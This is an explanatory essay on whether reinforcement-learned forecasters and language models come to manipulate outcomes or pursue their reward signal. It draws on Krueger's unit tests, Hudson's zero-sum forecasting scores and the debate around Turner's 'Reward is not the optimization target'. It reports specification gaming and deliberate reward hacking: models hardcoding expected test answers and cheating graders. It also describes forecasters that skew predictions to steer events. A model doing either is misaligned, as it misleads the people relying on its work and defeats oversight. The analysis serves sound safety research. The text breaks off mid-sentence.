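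Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a version of this contrast for language models. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the response when only the finished response earns a reward, but only in proportion to length when every token is rewarded. A late step can also become harder to learn while the learner is working on earlier ones. In the slow chain problem constructed by Li and colleagues, the learner becomes steadily less likely to choose the best action in a later state until it has mastered the earlier states.

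A learner can sometimes learn a long plan from shorter cases. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a small network trained to find the end of a chain of linked points and rewarded only for its final answer. If enough training examples start near the end of the chain, the network provably learns to follow the links one at a time, which also works on longer chains. Without such examples, its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. A forecaster might likewise learn to build momentum on questions where two forecasts are enough to move investors, then extend the method to questions that need ten.

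### Whether reinforcement learning adds new strategies

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how far language models can go beyond what they already do. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where software can check the answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

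In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the base models' rarest successes. Most of these included at least one valid solution, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model produce its existing solutions more often.

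An obvious objection was that these training runs were too short. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested models from ProRL, a project that trained for much longer and used several techniques to maintain exploration. They allowed roughly 1,000 to 16,000 attempts per question. Of about 3,400 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never did, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Chance would explain some changes in each direction, but not such an imbalance. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

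Other experiments found new abilities under particular conditions. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so that they controlled everything the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length didn't increase the share solved within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, increased that share on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. The earlier experiments by Yue and colleagues mostly tested skills that pretraining already covered well, which may explain much of the disagreement.

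Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model on a type of programming puzzle that it had failed in all 128 attempts. The model learned nothing when they rewarded only complete solutions. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which brought the success rate just above zero, and switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. On a harder type of puzzle, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

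So reinforcement learning can produce strategies that don't show up in a base model's samples, but it needs something to start from, such as partial credit or problems slightly too hard for the model. *Select and Improve* (2026) found the same with plans of several steps. After seeing examples that combined two sub-problems, models learned to combine up to five through reinforcement learning, but models that hadn't seen those examples didn't improve, even though they could solve each sub-problem alone.

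This dispute matters less for simple manipulation than for elaborate plans. A language model can already write "100%", so training can make an honest forecaster dishonest just by making answers it already gives more frequent. Forecasting scores also give partial credit when a little influence makes the outcome slightly more predictable.

### What replaces blind search

The ten-week plan seemed infeasible because the network had to find ten separate rises by chance. A language model has been trained on accounts of bank runs, sales techniques and self-fulfilling prophecies, and may already represent "build momentum" as a single strategy. If it adopted that strategy 1% of the time and always carried it through, escape would take about 1,350 units instead of 125 billion.

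Nobody has run this experiment on persuasion, but work on reasoning suggests that a small amount of relevant pretraining data can be enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. When Zhang and colleagues introduced problems in an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if 0.1% or less of the pretraining data came from that setting, but worked well once the share reached 1%. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) attributes some failures of exploration to models trying too few of the strategies they already know. Its method steers the model to try different strategies, then trains it to use the successful ones without prompting.

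Demonstrations can give a model a strategy it lacks. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A developer could accidentally demonstrate manipulation to a forecaster, for instance by fine-tuning it on the predictions of analysts who talk up their own investments.

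The data can also come from other policies. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses separate explorer models to search for varied solutions and trains the main model on what they find. The explorers can behave far more erratically than a model meant for release, because the main model doesn't have to copy their failures. Similarly, a forecaster trained on the records of a predecessor that made more extreme forecasts could learn, without trying any itself, that such forecasts score well.

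Reasoning before answering further reduces the need for real trials. A model that works through how investors would react to forecasts of 60%, 80% and 100% can estimate the score for each and publish only one. The habit of considering readers' reactions also applies to every question, so training can reinforce it on easy questions and the model can then use it on new ones. That habit leads to manipulation only if the model picks its forecast for the score rather than for accuracy.

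### A barrier or a delay

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that convergence theorems don't describe real agents because real agents don't try every action, and an AI that did would soon destroy itself. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden accepts that incomplete exploration could matter if reward departs from the intended task only in rare situations, such as the AI seizing control of its own reward. Finnveden finds this less plausible if small departures are everywhere, because the agent could then almost always do a little better by considering what the grader will reward. Forecasts that influence outcomes smoothly are much closer to the second case, since a predictor can gain a little on nearly every influential question by adjusting its answer slightly.

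Limited exploration can, in practice, keep a learner from finding long manipulative plans. A softmax policy gives every forecast a probability above zero, so in principle the wait is always finite, but no developer can pay for 125 billion units of training. The barrier weakens as a plan's starting probability rises, and developers have good reasons to adopt methods that raise that probability. Better pretraining, demonstrations and reasoning all help a forecaster with legitimate work, and may also make manipulative plans easier to find.

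Crude ways of increasing exploration are less of a threat. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that rewarding a model for more random output doesn't guarantee that it will sample useful rare strategies, and that drawing more samples takes a lot of compute.

Developers could check a model for manipulative strategies before training begins, but finding none is weak evidence that they are absent unless the sample is very large. If a strategy never appears in 128 independent samples, its probability could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In the model that Clay and colleagues started at 0.5%, a check of this size would have missed the behaviour more than half the time, and training then made it about 20 times as common.

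## Experiments with small learners that could influence their own data

A network may forecast honestly only because it never produced a manipulative forecast during training. To rule this out, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" in which the manipulative output is easy to find. In each, a learner can improve its later results by doing slightly worse now. It fails if it learns to do this, because the training is meant to improve only its current results.

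### A prediction test and a game against oneself

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for both is best for the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the next loss. If that variance is above 0.25, a perfect minimiser of total loss would keep making this false prediction.

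The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player always scores higher by defecting, but both players score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't see.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

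Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a policy with one parameter, giving future rewards zero weight. This makes the learner myopic, so it should defect.

The plain learners almost always passed both tests. In the prediction test, the gradient lacks the influence term, so nothing pushes the prediction away from zero. In the game, policy gradients don't capture the benefit of cooperating because, unlike the investors' response in the start-up example, it arrives one step later, in a reward that the software credits to a different action.

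### Selection on top of training

Developers usually compare several models, checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) or settings, and keep whichever performs best. This process, called outer-loop selection, can reward behaviour that the gradient updates do not reinforce.

Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, an automated method that trains many learners in parallel and, after a fixed interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the size of the updates. Because it copies the learners' parameters, a behaviour can spread through the population even when every gradient update weakens it.

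With this selection added, learners often failed both tests. They failed more often when the population was larger (it ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners in the game) and when selection was more frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates a lot, and frequent selection gives more chances to copy it.

One cause is a longer optimisation horizon. If selection happens every ten steps, a learner's reward at the tenth step depends partly on what it did at the ninth, so selection can favour cooperation even though each gradient update favours defection. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner to raise its total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

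Population-based training caused failures even when it selected learners after every step using only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current policy and its current state. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, and selection copies it over one of the others. At the next step the new defector earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. If we follow the example further and ignore the gradient updates, both defectors soon earn −0.5, less than the cooperators' 0. Selection then replaces them one at a time until all five cooperate again.

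Selection could affect forecasters in a similar way. Suppose developers train many copies of the start-up forecaster, each serving a different group of companies. Ordinary updates pull the copies towards 60%, but random variation leaves some at 55% and others at 65%. Their expected Brier scores are −0.245 and −0.235 respectively, so selecting for higher scores favours the copies that overstate the start-ups' chances. This preference is weak, since each copy would need to forecast for about 940 companies before the difference reached twice its standard error. If the developers instead compared all the copies on the same past outcomes, no copy could gain by influencing outcomes, and a forecast of 60% would score best.

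This matters for safety methods that depend on myopic training. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent only for the immediate result of each step and an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The agent then has no incentive to learn multi-step tricks that the overseer doesn't understand. But developers might reintroduce that incentive if they chose among such agents by their long-run results.

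### Q-learning without selection

A learner can also fail the game without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a value-based method, again with no weight on future rewards. The learner chose the action with the higher average reward so far, except 10% of the time, when it explored at random. In three of the first five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Across all 30 runs, it failed in 10 and learned to defect in the other 20.

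If the previous move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would learn to defect. But it tends to repeat its moves. While it is mostly cooperating, its occasional defections earn 0.5, which raises the average for defecting until the learner switches. Its repeated defections then earn −0.5 each, which lowers that average until it goes back to cooperating.

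In the failed runs, the averages for both actions stayed near −0.07. A learner that cooperates a fraction c of the time earns an average of −(1 − c)/2 per step, so −0.07 corresponds to cooperating 86% of the time.

The failures required a special starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of earning −0.5 by defecting and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting the weight on future rewards to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is poor evidence that Q-learning often fails this way.

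It's also unclear whether the cooperation would last. It persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they haven't proved that it continues indefinitely. The theorem by Bell and colleagues implies that a learner whose exploration gradually fades can't converge to cooperation here, since defecting always yields half a point more. But the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that switches between cooperating and defecting forever, and the learner in these experiments never stopped exploring.

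Research on whether pricing software can learn to collude covers a closely comparable case, in which two separate Q-learners play each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) finds that their value estimates tend to move together, which keeps both nearly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that such cooperation can persist in the short run but not in the long run. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) likewise find that apparently stable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a long but temporary phase. These results don't settle what happens when a learner plays its past self, but they suggest that even 50,000 steps could be too few to tell.

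The pricing research also suggests a remedy, which is to update the estimates for both actions at every step. Standard Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it took, so the other estimate can stay out of date for a long time. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* shows that cooperation can't persist when the software updates both. This requires knowing what the other action would have earned, which is easy in a simple game but usually impossible when a published forecast has already affected the public.

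### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a different remedy. The developers run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a new copy at each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy. Under population-based training, that next learner is a competitor, so cooperating lowers a learner's chance of ranking in the top 20%.

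Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of the plain learners, and Q-learning no longer cooperated most of the time in any run. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method worked much less well in a more complicated simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article the reader will click and puts one at the top of the page. Readers become more interested in the topic they see there. They also become more loyal to the site if the article suits them, and loyal types of reader visit more often. Any recommender therefore changes its audience, and Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether outer-loop selection would increase the change.

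The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A single type of reader usually dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

Accurate recommenders tend to show people the same favourite topics repeatedly, which changes their interests even if nothing in training rewards the change. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders at equal levels of accuracy. Recommenders trained with selection changed people's interests more than ordinarily trained ones only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed them less when accuracy was low. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. That is plausible, but accuracy is an awkward measure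 of strength here because a recommender also becomes more accurate when its audience becomes easier to predict.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in this simulation when combined with selection. Without selection, it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the site all start with the same readers, but their audiences diverge as the recommenders influence them. A recommender that moves to another copy then serves readers with different tastes, and what it learned on the previous copy may no longer apply.

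*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reused the simulation with 100 random seeds. In these runs, context swapping at first reduced the drift in readers' interests, because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up drifting further than they did without swapping.

Their own method changes the score used for selection. In its simplest version, the software scores each recommender by how well it would have done if readers' interests had stayed as they were at the start, so a recommender gains no advantage in selection by changing those interests. Drift fell with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Because only the selection score changed, the result is good evidence that selection caused part of the original drift.

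Readers' interests still drifted, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. A developer who sees an audience change therefore can't conclude that the training rewarded the change. The method also needs an estimate of what readers would have done if their interests had not changed, which is much harder to get on a real site than in a simulation.

### Forecasts that steer a decision

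Hudson tested what happens when the gradient includes the influence term. A model forecasts which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions. A simulated decision-maker with randomly chosen preferences uses the forecasts to favour actions that seem likely to turn out well. The model's loss is based on the log score for the action taken, and the gradient passes through the forecast's effect on the decision.

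Without any countermeasure, the model learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. Its accuracy on the chosen actions rose more than under any other training method. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time.

The problem reinforces itself during training. If the model's forecast for an action is badly wrong, the model can improve its expected score by making that action less likely to be chosen. The gradient may also push against correcting the forecast if the correction would make the action more attractive.

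In Hudson's solution, forecasters compete for a fixed total of points. Each receives its ordinary score minus the average score of the others on the same outcome. In the earlier example from Othman and Sandholm, a lone forecaster scored by the log rule gains by understating action A's 50% chance of success, so that the decision-maker picks B. Suppose instead that two forecasters give the correct 25% for B, and the decision-maker relies on the more favourable forecast for each action.

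| First forecast for A | Second forecast for A | Action taken | First forecaster's expected score | Second forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one forecaster lies, the decision-maker still picks A and the liar loses points to its rival. If both lie, they get the more predictable action, but their ordinary scores rise equally, so the difference stays at zero. Either could then gain 0.22 by returning to the honest forecast. Overstating B's chances doesn't help either, since the decision-maker would pick B and expose the error.

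Hudson proves that this holds for any number of actions if at least two forecasters know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports), the decision-maker takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, the kind in Othman and Sandholm's result, only zero-sum rules of this form can provide such incentives. Forecasts for the other actions needn't be accurate, but if a forecaster lies about them too drastically, its rival can gain.

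One network can play both forecasters during training. In the simplest version, the software compares the network's forecast with a copy of that forecast, which the software treats as a constant. The difference between their scores is zero whichever action the decision-maker takes, so the influence term vanishes and only the accuracy term remains. A second version uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to produce two slightly different forecasts. With both versions, accuracy kept improving across all eight actions, and the decision-maker got better results than with the untreated model.

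Hudson then tried to remove manipulation from models that had already learned it. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the gradient through the decision, as expected, since the two methods produce nearly the same updates. Competition between two different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and led to higher accuracy and better decisions. This improvement was statistically significant compared with blocking the gradient, but not compared with competition against an identical copy.

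A likely reason is that a manipulative model's forecasts have steered the decision-maker away from certain actions, so its false forecasts about them are rarely tested. When two forecasters disagree about an action, the more accurate one gains if the decision-maker takes it. Hudson suggests that this helps training get unstuck. The main results also held with the Brier score, with more than two forecasters, and with models pretrained on historical data. Hudson hasn't yet shown that they hold outside this small simulation, and the theorem doesn't cover forecasters with different information.

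### From small learners to large models

Experiments like these can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce manipulation. If population-based training makes a myopic learner with a single parameter cooperate, then myopic gradient updates don't guarantee a myopic result. But the failure rates don't carry over to large models, because these tasks make the incentive so easy to pursue. Random variation can easily produce a cooperative learner when there is only one parameter to change, while the changes needed for manipulation might be much rarer in a large network. A developer who picks the best of a dozen checkpoints also applies far less selection than the 200 rounds of it in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation. Hudson's model didn't have to learn its influence, because the software calculated it exactly.

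Running the same game on a large language model wouldn't be a straightforward replication. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal from the team that ran the original experiments, notes that the test evaluates learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained model already has habits. Researchers would have to either explain the goal in a prompt, which could strongly affect the result, or fine-tune the model with myopic reinforcement learning. According to the proposal, cooperation after such fine-tuning would be a serious warning sign. But the model might cooperate because it is imitating cooperative people in its training data, or defect because it recognises the test from that data. The proposal therefore suggests more complex environments that a model would be less likely to recognise, and a commenter suggests an invented language to make simple imitation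 less likely.

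## The argument over whether a trained system pursues its reward

Ideal-agent analysis assumes that a forecaster chooses its forecasts for the scores they will receive. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce systems that choose this way. Other researchers disputed nearly every step of the argument.

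### Turner's case

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward over completing the task when it can't do both. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

In a policy-gradient update, the reward determines how far the parameters move after each sampled output, but the network may never receive the reward as an input. Suppose someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The updates strengthen whatever led to that result, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. If the AI later works out that the button causes the updates, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened plans aimed at the button.

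Turner argues that although training favours whatever earns the most reward, it favours wanting reward no more strongly than anything else that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object it ever sees, training selects just as much for reaching red objects as for seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

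Turner also rejects the appeal to convergence theorems, because real agents don't try every action. They may even have a reason to avoid some actions. For example, an AI that cares about clearing up trash could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn from rewarded attempts without planning in a model of the world. Even with these methods, Turner expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, though not primarily. But he concludes in the essay that any reasoning that assumes AI maximises reward is suspect until it has other support. That would include using the theorems of Oesterheld and colleagues to predict what a trained forecaster will say.

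### Does training favour seeking reward?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputes the claim about selection. Rewards almost never match the intended task exactly, so a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world can get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He expects gradient descent to favour this behaviour over time. Limited exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which Christiano calls "an extremely strong condition".

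Turner answers that an agent influences which experiences it learns from. An agent that has always received a reward of 1 for collecting raspberries might face a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that getting the blueberry would train it to pursue blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and so avoid any update that would push it towards them. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, finds this combination of abilities bizarre. An agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and Cannell expects any sensible planning agent to go for the blueberry. Turner compares the blueberry to a vice, which people can learn to avoid because they know it is habit-forming.

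The exchange depends on what the agent already wants, so the order in which it learns things matters. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, points out that reward and task completion may go together in all the early examples. An agent could learn from these to want reward, task completion or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it mostly wants to complete the task and becomes aware of its own training, it may deliberately avoid situations where reward and task completion diverge. Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, adds that the agent needn't avoid them deliberately, because incomplete exploration alone could leave it with a goal other than reward long before training converges.

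Wei Dai suggests how an agent could come to want reward later. An agent that can see its reward and is curious about the number might wonder whether to try to increase it. If a slightly different agent would answer yes and earn more, training would push the original agent in that direction. Quintin Pope replies that policy gradients wouldn't do this, because they can't strengthen an answer the agent never tries. Matthew Gray thinks the mathematics does produce such a push if the network already contains the relevant machinery.

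A small calculation with the start-up forecaster shows how both could be right. Suppose its typical forecast is

0.6 + w × h

where h measures how strongly the network computes that a higher forecast would score better, and w measures how much this affects its forecast. With policy gradients, the average push on the forecast is 0.1, as before. The push on w is therefore 0.1h and the push on h is 0.1w. If both start at zero, neither changes. But if the network already computes which forecasts would score better, so that h is above zero, training starts to connect that computation to the forecast. A language model that has read about scoring rules and investor behaviour may well start in this position.

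### Systems that plan

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that the essay's argument fails even if limited to model-free training, because such training can produce a network that plans. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network to choose between two levers, and only the left one pays out. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the payouts swap after training has stopped. A network with a memory that sees its past rewards, and has trained through enough swaps, switches to the right lever after perhaps five failures, with no change to its parameters. This network uses a model of the levers to pursue reward, even though REINFORCE itself has no such model.

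Gwern's other example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches through possible future moves. With enough search, errors in the network's evaluations no longer affect which move it chooses, and only the true result of the game matters. Such programs will give up pieces if that makes winning more likely. Turner replies that in practice most of the program's skill comes from the learned evaluations, which could track something that usually accompanied winning. Turner would accept that a system pursues reward if most of its optimisation came from searching directly for reward, and thinks the key factor is probably how much of the system's computation goes into search while it is running.

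This concession covers a forecaster that simulates readers' reactions and searches for the best-scoring forecast. Such a system would be a score-maximiser by design, whatever training had done to its parameters. The lever example suggests a less obvious case, in which a forecaster receives its past forecasts, outcomes and scores as part of each question. It might infer that bold forecasts have been coming true, and become bolder without further training.

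### Was the point already known?

Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger replied that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper they co-wrote, already contained the essay's basic idea. The paper distinguishes the objective that training uses to select a network from any objective the network itself pursues. Hubinger thought most serious alignment researchers understood the difference. Another commenter quoted a 2019 report by K. Eric Drexler, which also says that reinforcement-learning systems aren't themselves reward-seekers.

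Turner objected to calling reward an "objective", even the objective of training, because it encourages people to reason about what the reward function favours and forget how the updates work. Van Merwijk thought the disagreement was mostly about terminology. Turner later gave earlier writers somewhat more credit but said the mistake was still common, citing a talk in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seemed to present reward maximisation as the normal result of reinforcement learning.

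The paper mainly concerns a network that appears to pursue the training objective while pursuing a different one. This concern makes sense only if training can produce a network whose goal isn't reward, so the paper's position matches Turner's on that point. Both positions can still differ from Christiano's on how often training produces such a network.

### Gaming the task and seeking the signal

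By 2025, language models were often cheating on their tasks, for example by writing programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Many people asked Turner whether this refuted the 2022 essay. Turner replied in a later essay that people were using "reward hacking" for two different things. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce highly rewarded outputs, as the models did when they wrote those programs. Reward optimisation means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. The 2022 essay was about reward optimisation, and Turner cites an experiment in which a model almost never tampered with its own reward.

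Evidence about models' motives has become harder to interpret. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that systems used to find reward hacks by accident, while recent models often reason about how they are being evaluated and cheat on purpose. Turner doesn't think this reasoning settles whether models value reward. A model that writes about getting a higher reward might value it, but it might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and found that models sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning went on.

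Turner has withdrawn one argument from 2022, which assumed that an agent would develop its main goals before it knew what reward was, much as people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. That text also includes claims that clever AIs always try to maximise reward, and the models may act accordingly. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

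Two predictions make this testable. Turner's main prediction is that no published result will show a system that meets all of these conditions:

- It chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it.
- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

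The other prediction, about the cause, would fail only if such a system appeared and researchers also showed that stories about AI didn't cause its behaviour, perhaps by reproducing that behaviour in a model trained without such stories.

A forecaster could manipulate outcomes without contradicting either prediction. When the start-up forecaster announces 100%, it doesn't alter its score or deceive the grader. The software correctly scores an event that the forecast has made more likely. This is specification gaming by Turner's later criteria, and Turner agrees that specification gaming is common. The 2022 definition is broader. If the task is to give accurate probabilities, a forecaster that reliably sacrificed accuracy for a higher score would arguably meet that definition.

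### Reporting beliefs or choosing scores

Two networks could therefore have the same forecasting record for different reasons. A belief-reporting network estimates how likely the event is and outputs that estimate, while a score-choosing network works out which forecast would score best and outputs that forecast. Under a strictly proper score, they give the same answer whenever the forecast can't influence the event.

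Most training so far has involved questions of this kind. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and accompanying news headlines, and it matched or beat the accuracy of much larger models. Success on such a dataset is equally good evidence for either kind of network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about AI in general. Some people expect powerful systems to pursue reward, others expect them to have a collection of reinforced habits, and others expect them to pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal, but any of these systems could behave in highly rewarded ways during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that the same training behaviour can lead to radically different results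 after deployment, and that a system might revise its motives by reflecting on them.

Researchers disagree about what a network trained on past questions would do once people started acting on its forecasts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a supervised system that continues to act as if its answers had no effect, even when they do. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, argue that the training data don't determine this, because networks that ignore their influence and networks that exploit it fit past records equally well. They think the safest network would ignore every connection between its forecasts and the world, but that such a network is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train one.

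Ignoring influence also makes forecasts less accurate. If past records suggest that half of such start-ups succeed, a network that ignores its readers' reactions would forecast 50%, and the investors' response would make the actual chance 55%. The forecast is wrong, but the network didn't choose it to influence the investors.

Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect a network trained on past questions to choose its forecasts by score, since doing so brings no advantage on those questions. Turner's account slightly favours the view that the network reports its beliefs, because training has strengthened whatever it did to estimate probabilities and has never strengthened comparing the effects of different forecasts. But by Turner's own reasoning about selection, training has equally favoured anything else that would have given the same answers.

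If developers train a predictor on live outcomes with ordinary gradient updates, it scores better by choosing the highest-scoring forecast. But the updates leave out the term for the forecast's influence on the outcome, and they push the predictor away from choosing forecasts this way. Christiano's argument depends on training favouring whatever scores better, which isn't true in this case.

If the network is trained with policy gradients on live outcomes and tries higher forecasts, both sides should expect it to start overstating the start-up's chances. They disagree about what it learns from this. On Turner's account, it may learn only to give high forecasts on questions about start-ups. On Christiano's account, a network that understands the world well enough should come to choose its forecasts on all questions by their expected scores.

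Asking the system a new kind of question could show which of these has happened. Suppose forecasting a fuel shortage makes drivers fill their tanks, so that a forecast probability of p makes the chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 40%, with an expected Brier score of −0.24. The best-scoring forecast is 0%, which calms drivers, lowers the chance to 20% and scores −0.20.

| What the network learned | Event with a fixed 60% chance | Start-up | Fuel shortage |
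|---|---|---|---|
| To report its beliefs | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| To go high on start-ups | 60% | 100% | 40%, or higher if it treats the question like a start-up |
| To choose the best-scoring forecast | 60% | 100% | 0% |

A broader habit could be harder to detect. A network that always moved to the nearer extreme would also forecast 100% for the start-up and 0% for the shortage. But it would forecast 100% for the event with a fixed 60% chance and lose 0.16 points, four times what it gains on each of the others. With equal numbers of all three questions, training would penalise that habit. To do well, the network would have to distinguish when its forecasts affect the outcome and in which direction. The more varied the questions, the closer its habits would come to choosing forecasts by score. This is the strongest reason to expect Christiano's prediction to hold for forecasters trained on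 a wide range of influential questions.

The pressure is much weaker when influential questions are rare. If one question in 50 resembles the start-up, choosing by score gains only 0.0008 points per question on average. Byrnes notes that regularisation, meaning any training pressure towards simpler or more familiar behaviour, can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward. A penalty for moving away from the base model might then be enough to keep a forecaster honest.

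An honest forecaster that wanted to stay honest might also try to protect itself from training, like the agent that avoids the blueberry. This would be difficult because training can reinforce small random variations in its answer around 60%. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to give exactly the same answer every time, and developers who want it to explore would probably prevent that.

Selection can also continue after training. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could favour manipulative predictors. Customers who buy whichever forecaster has the best record on events its forecasts influenced may favour one that overstates start-ups' chances, whether it does so out of habit or by comparing scores.

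## Experiments on language models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models with different aims can be hard to tell apart, just as belief-reporting and score-choosing forecasters can. If a grader rewards good work, a model that aims at good work behaves just like one that aims at the grader's approval. Several experiments now distinguish these aims, and others test whether models learn through training to influence the people or events that determine their reward. In nearly all of these experiments, the reward came from a task check or somebody's approval, not from forecasts of events the model could influence, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasters.

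### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing those beliefs:

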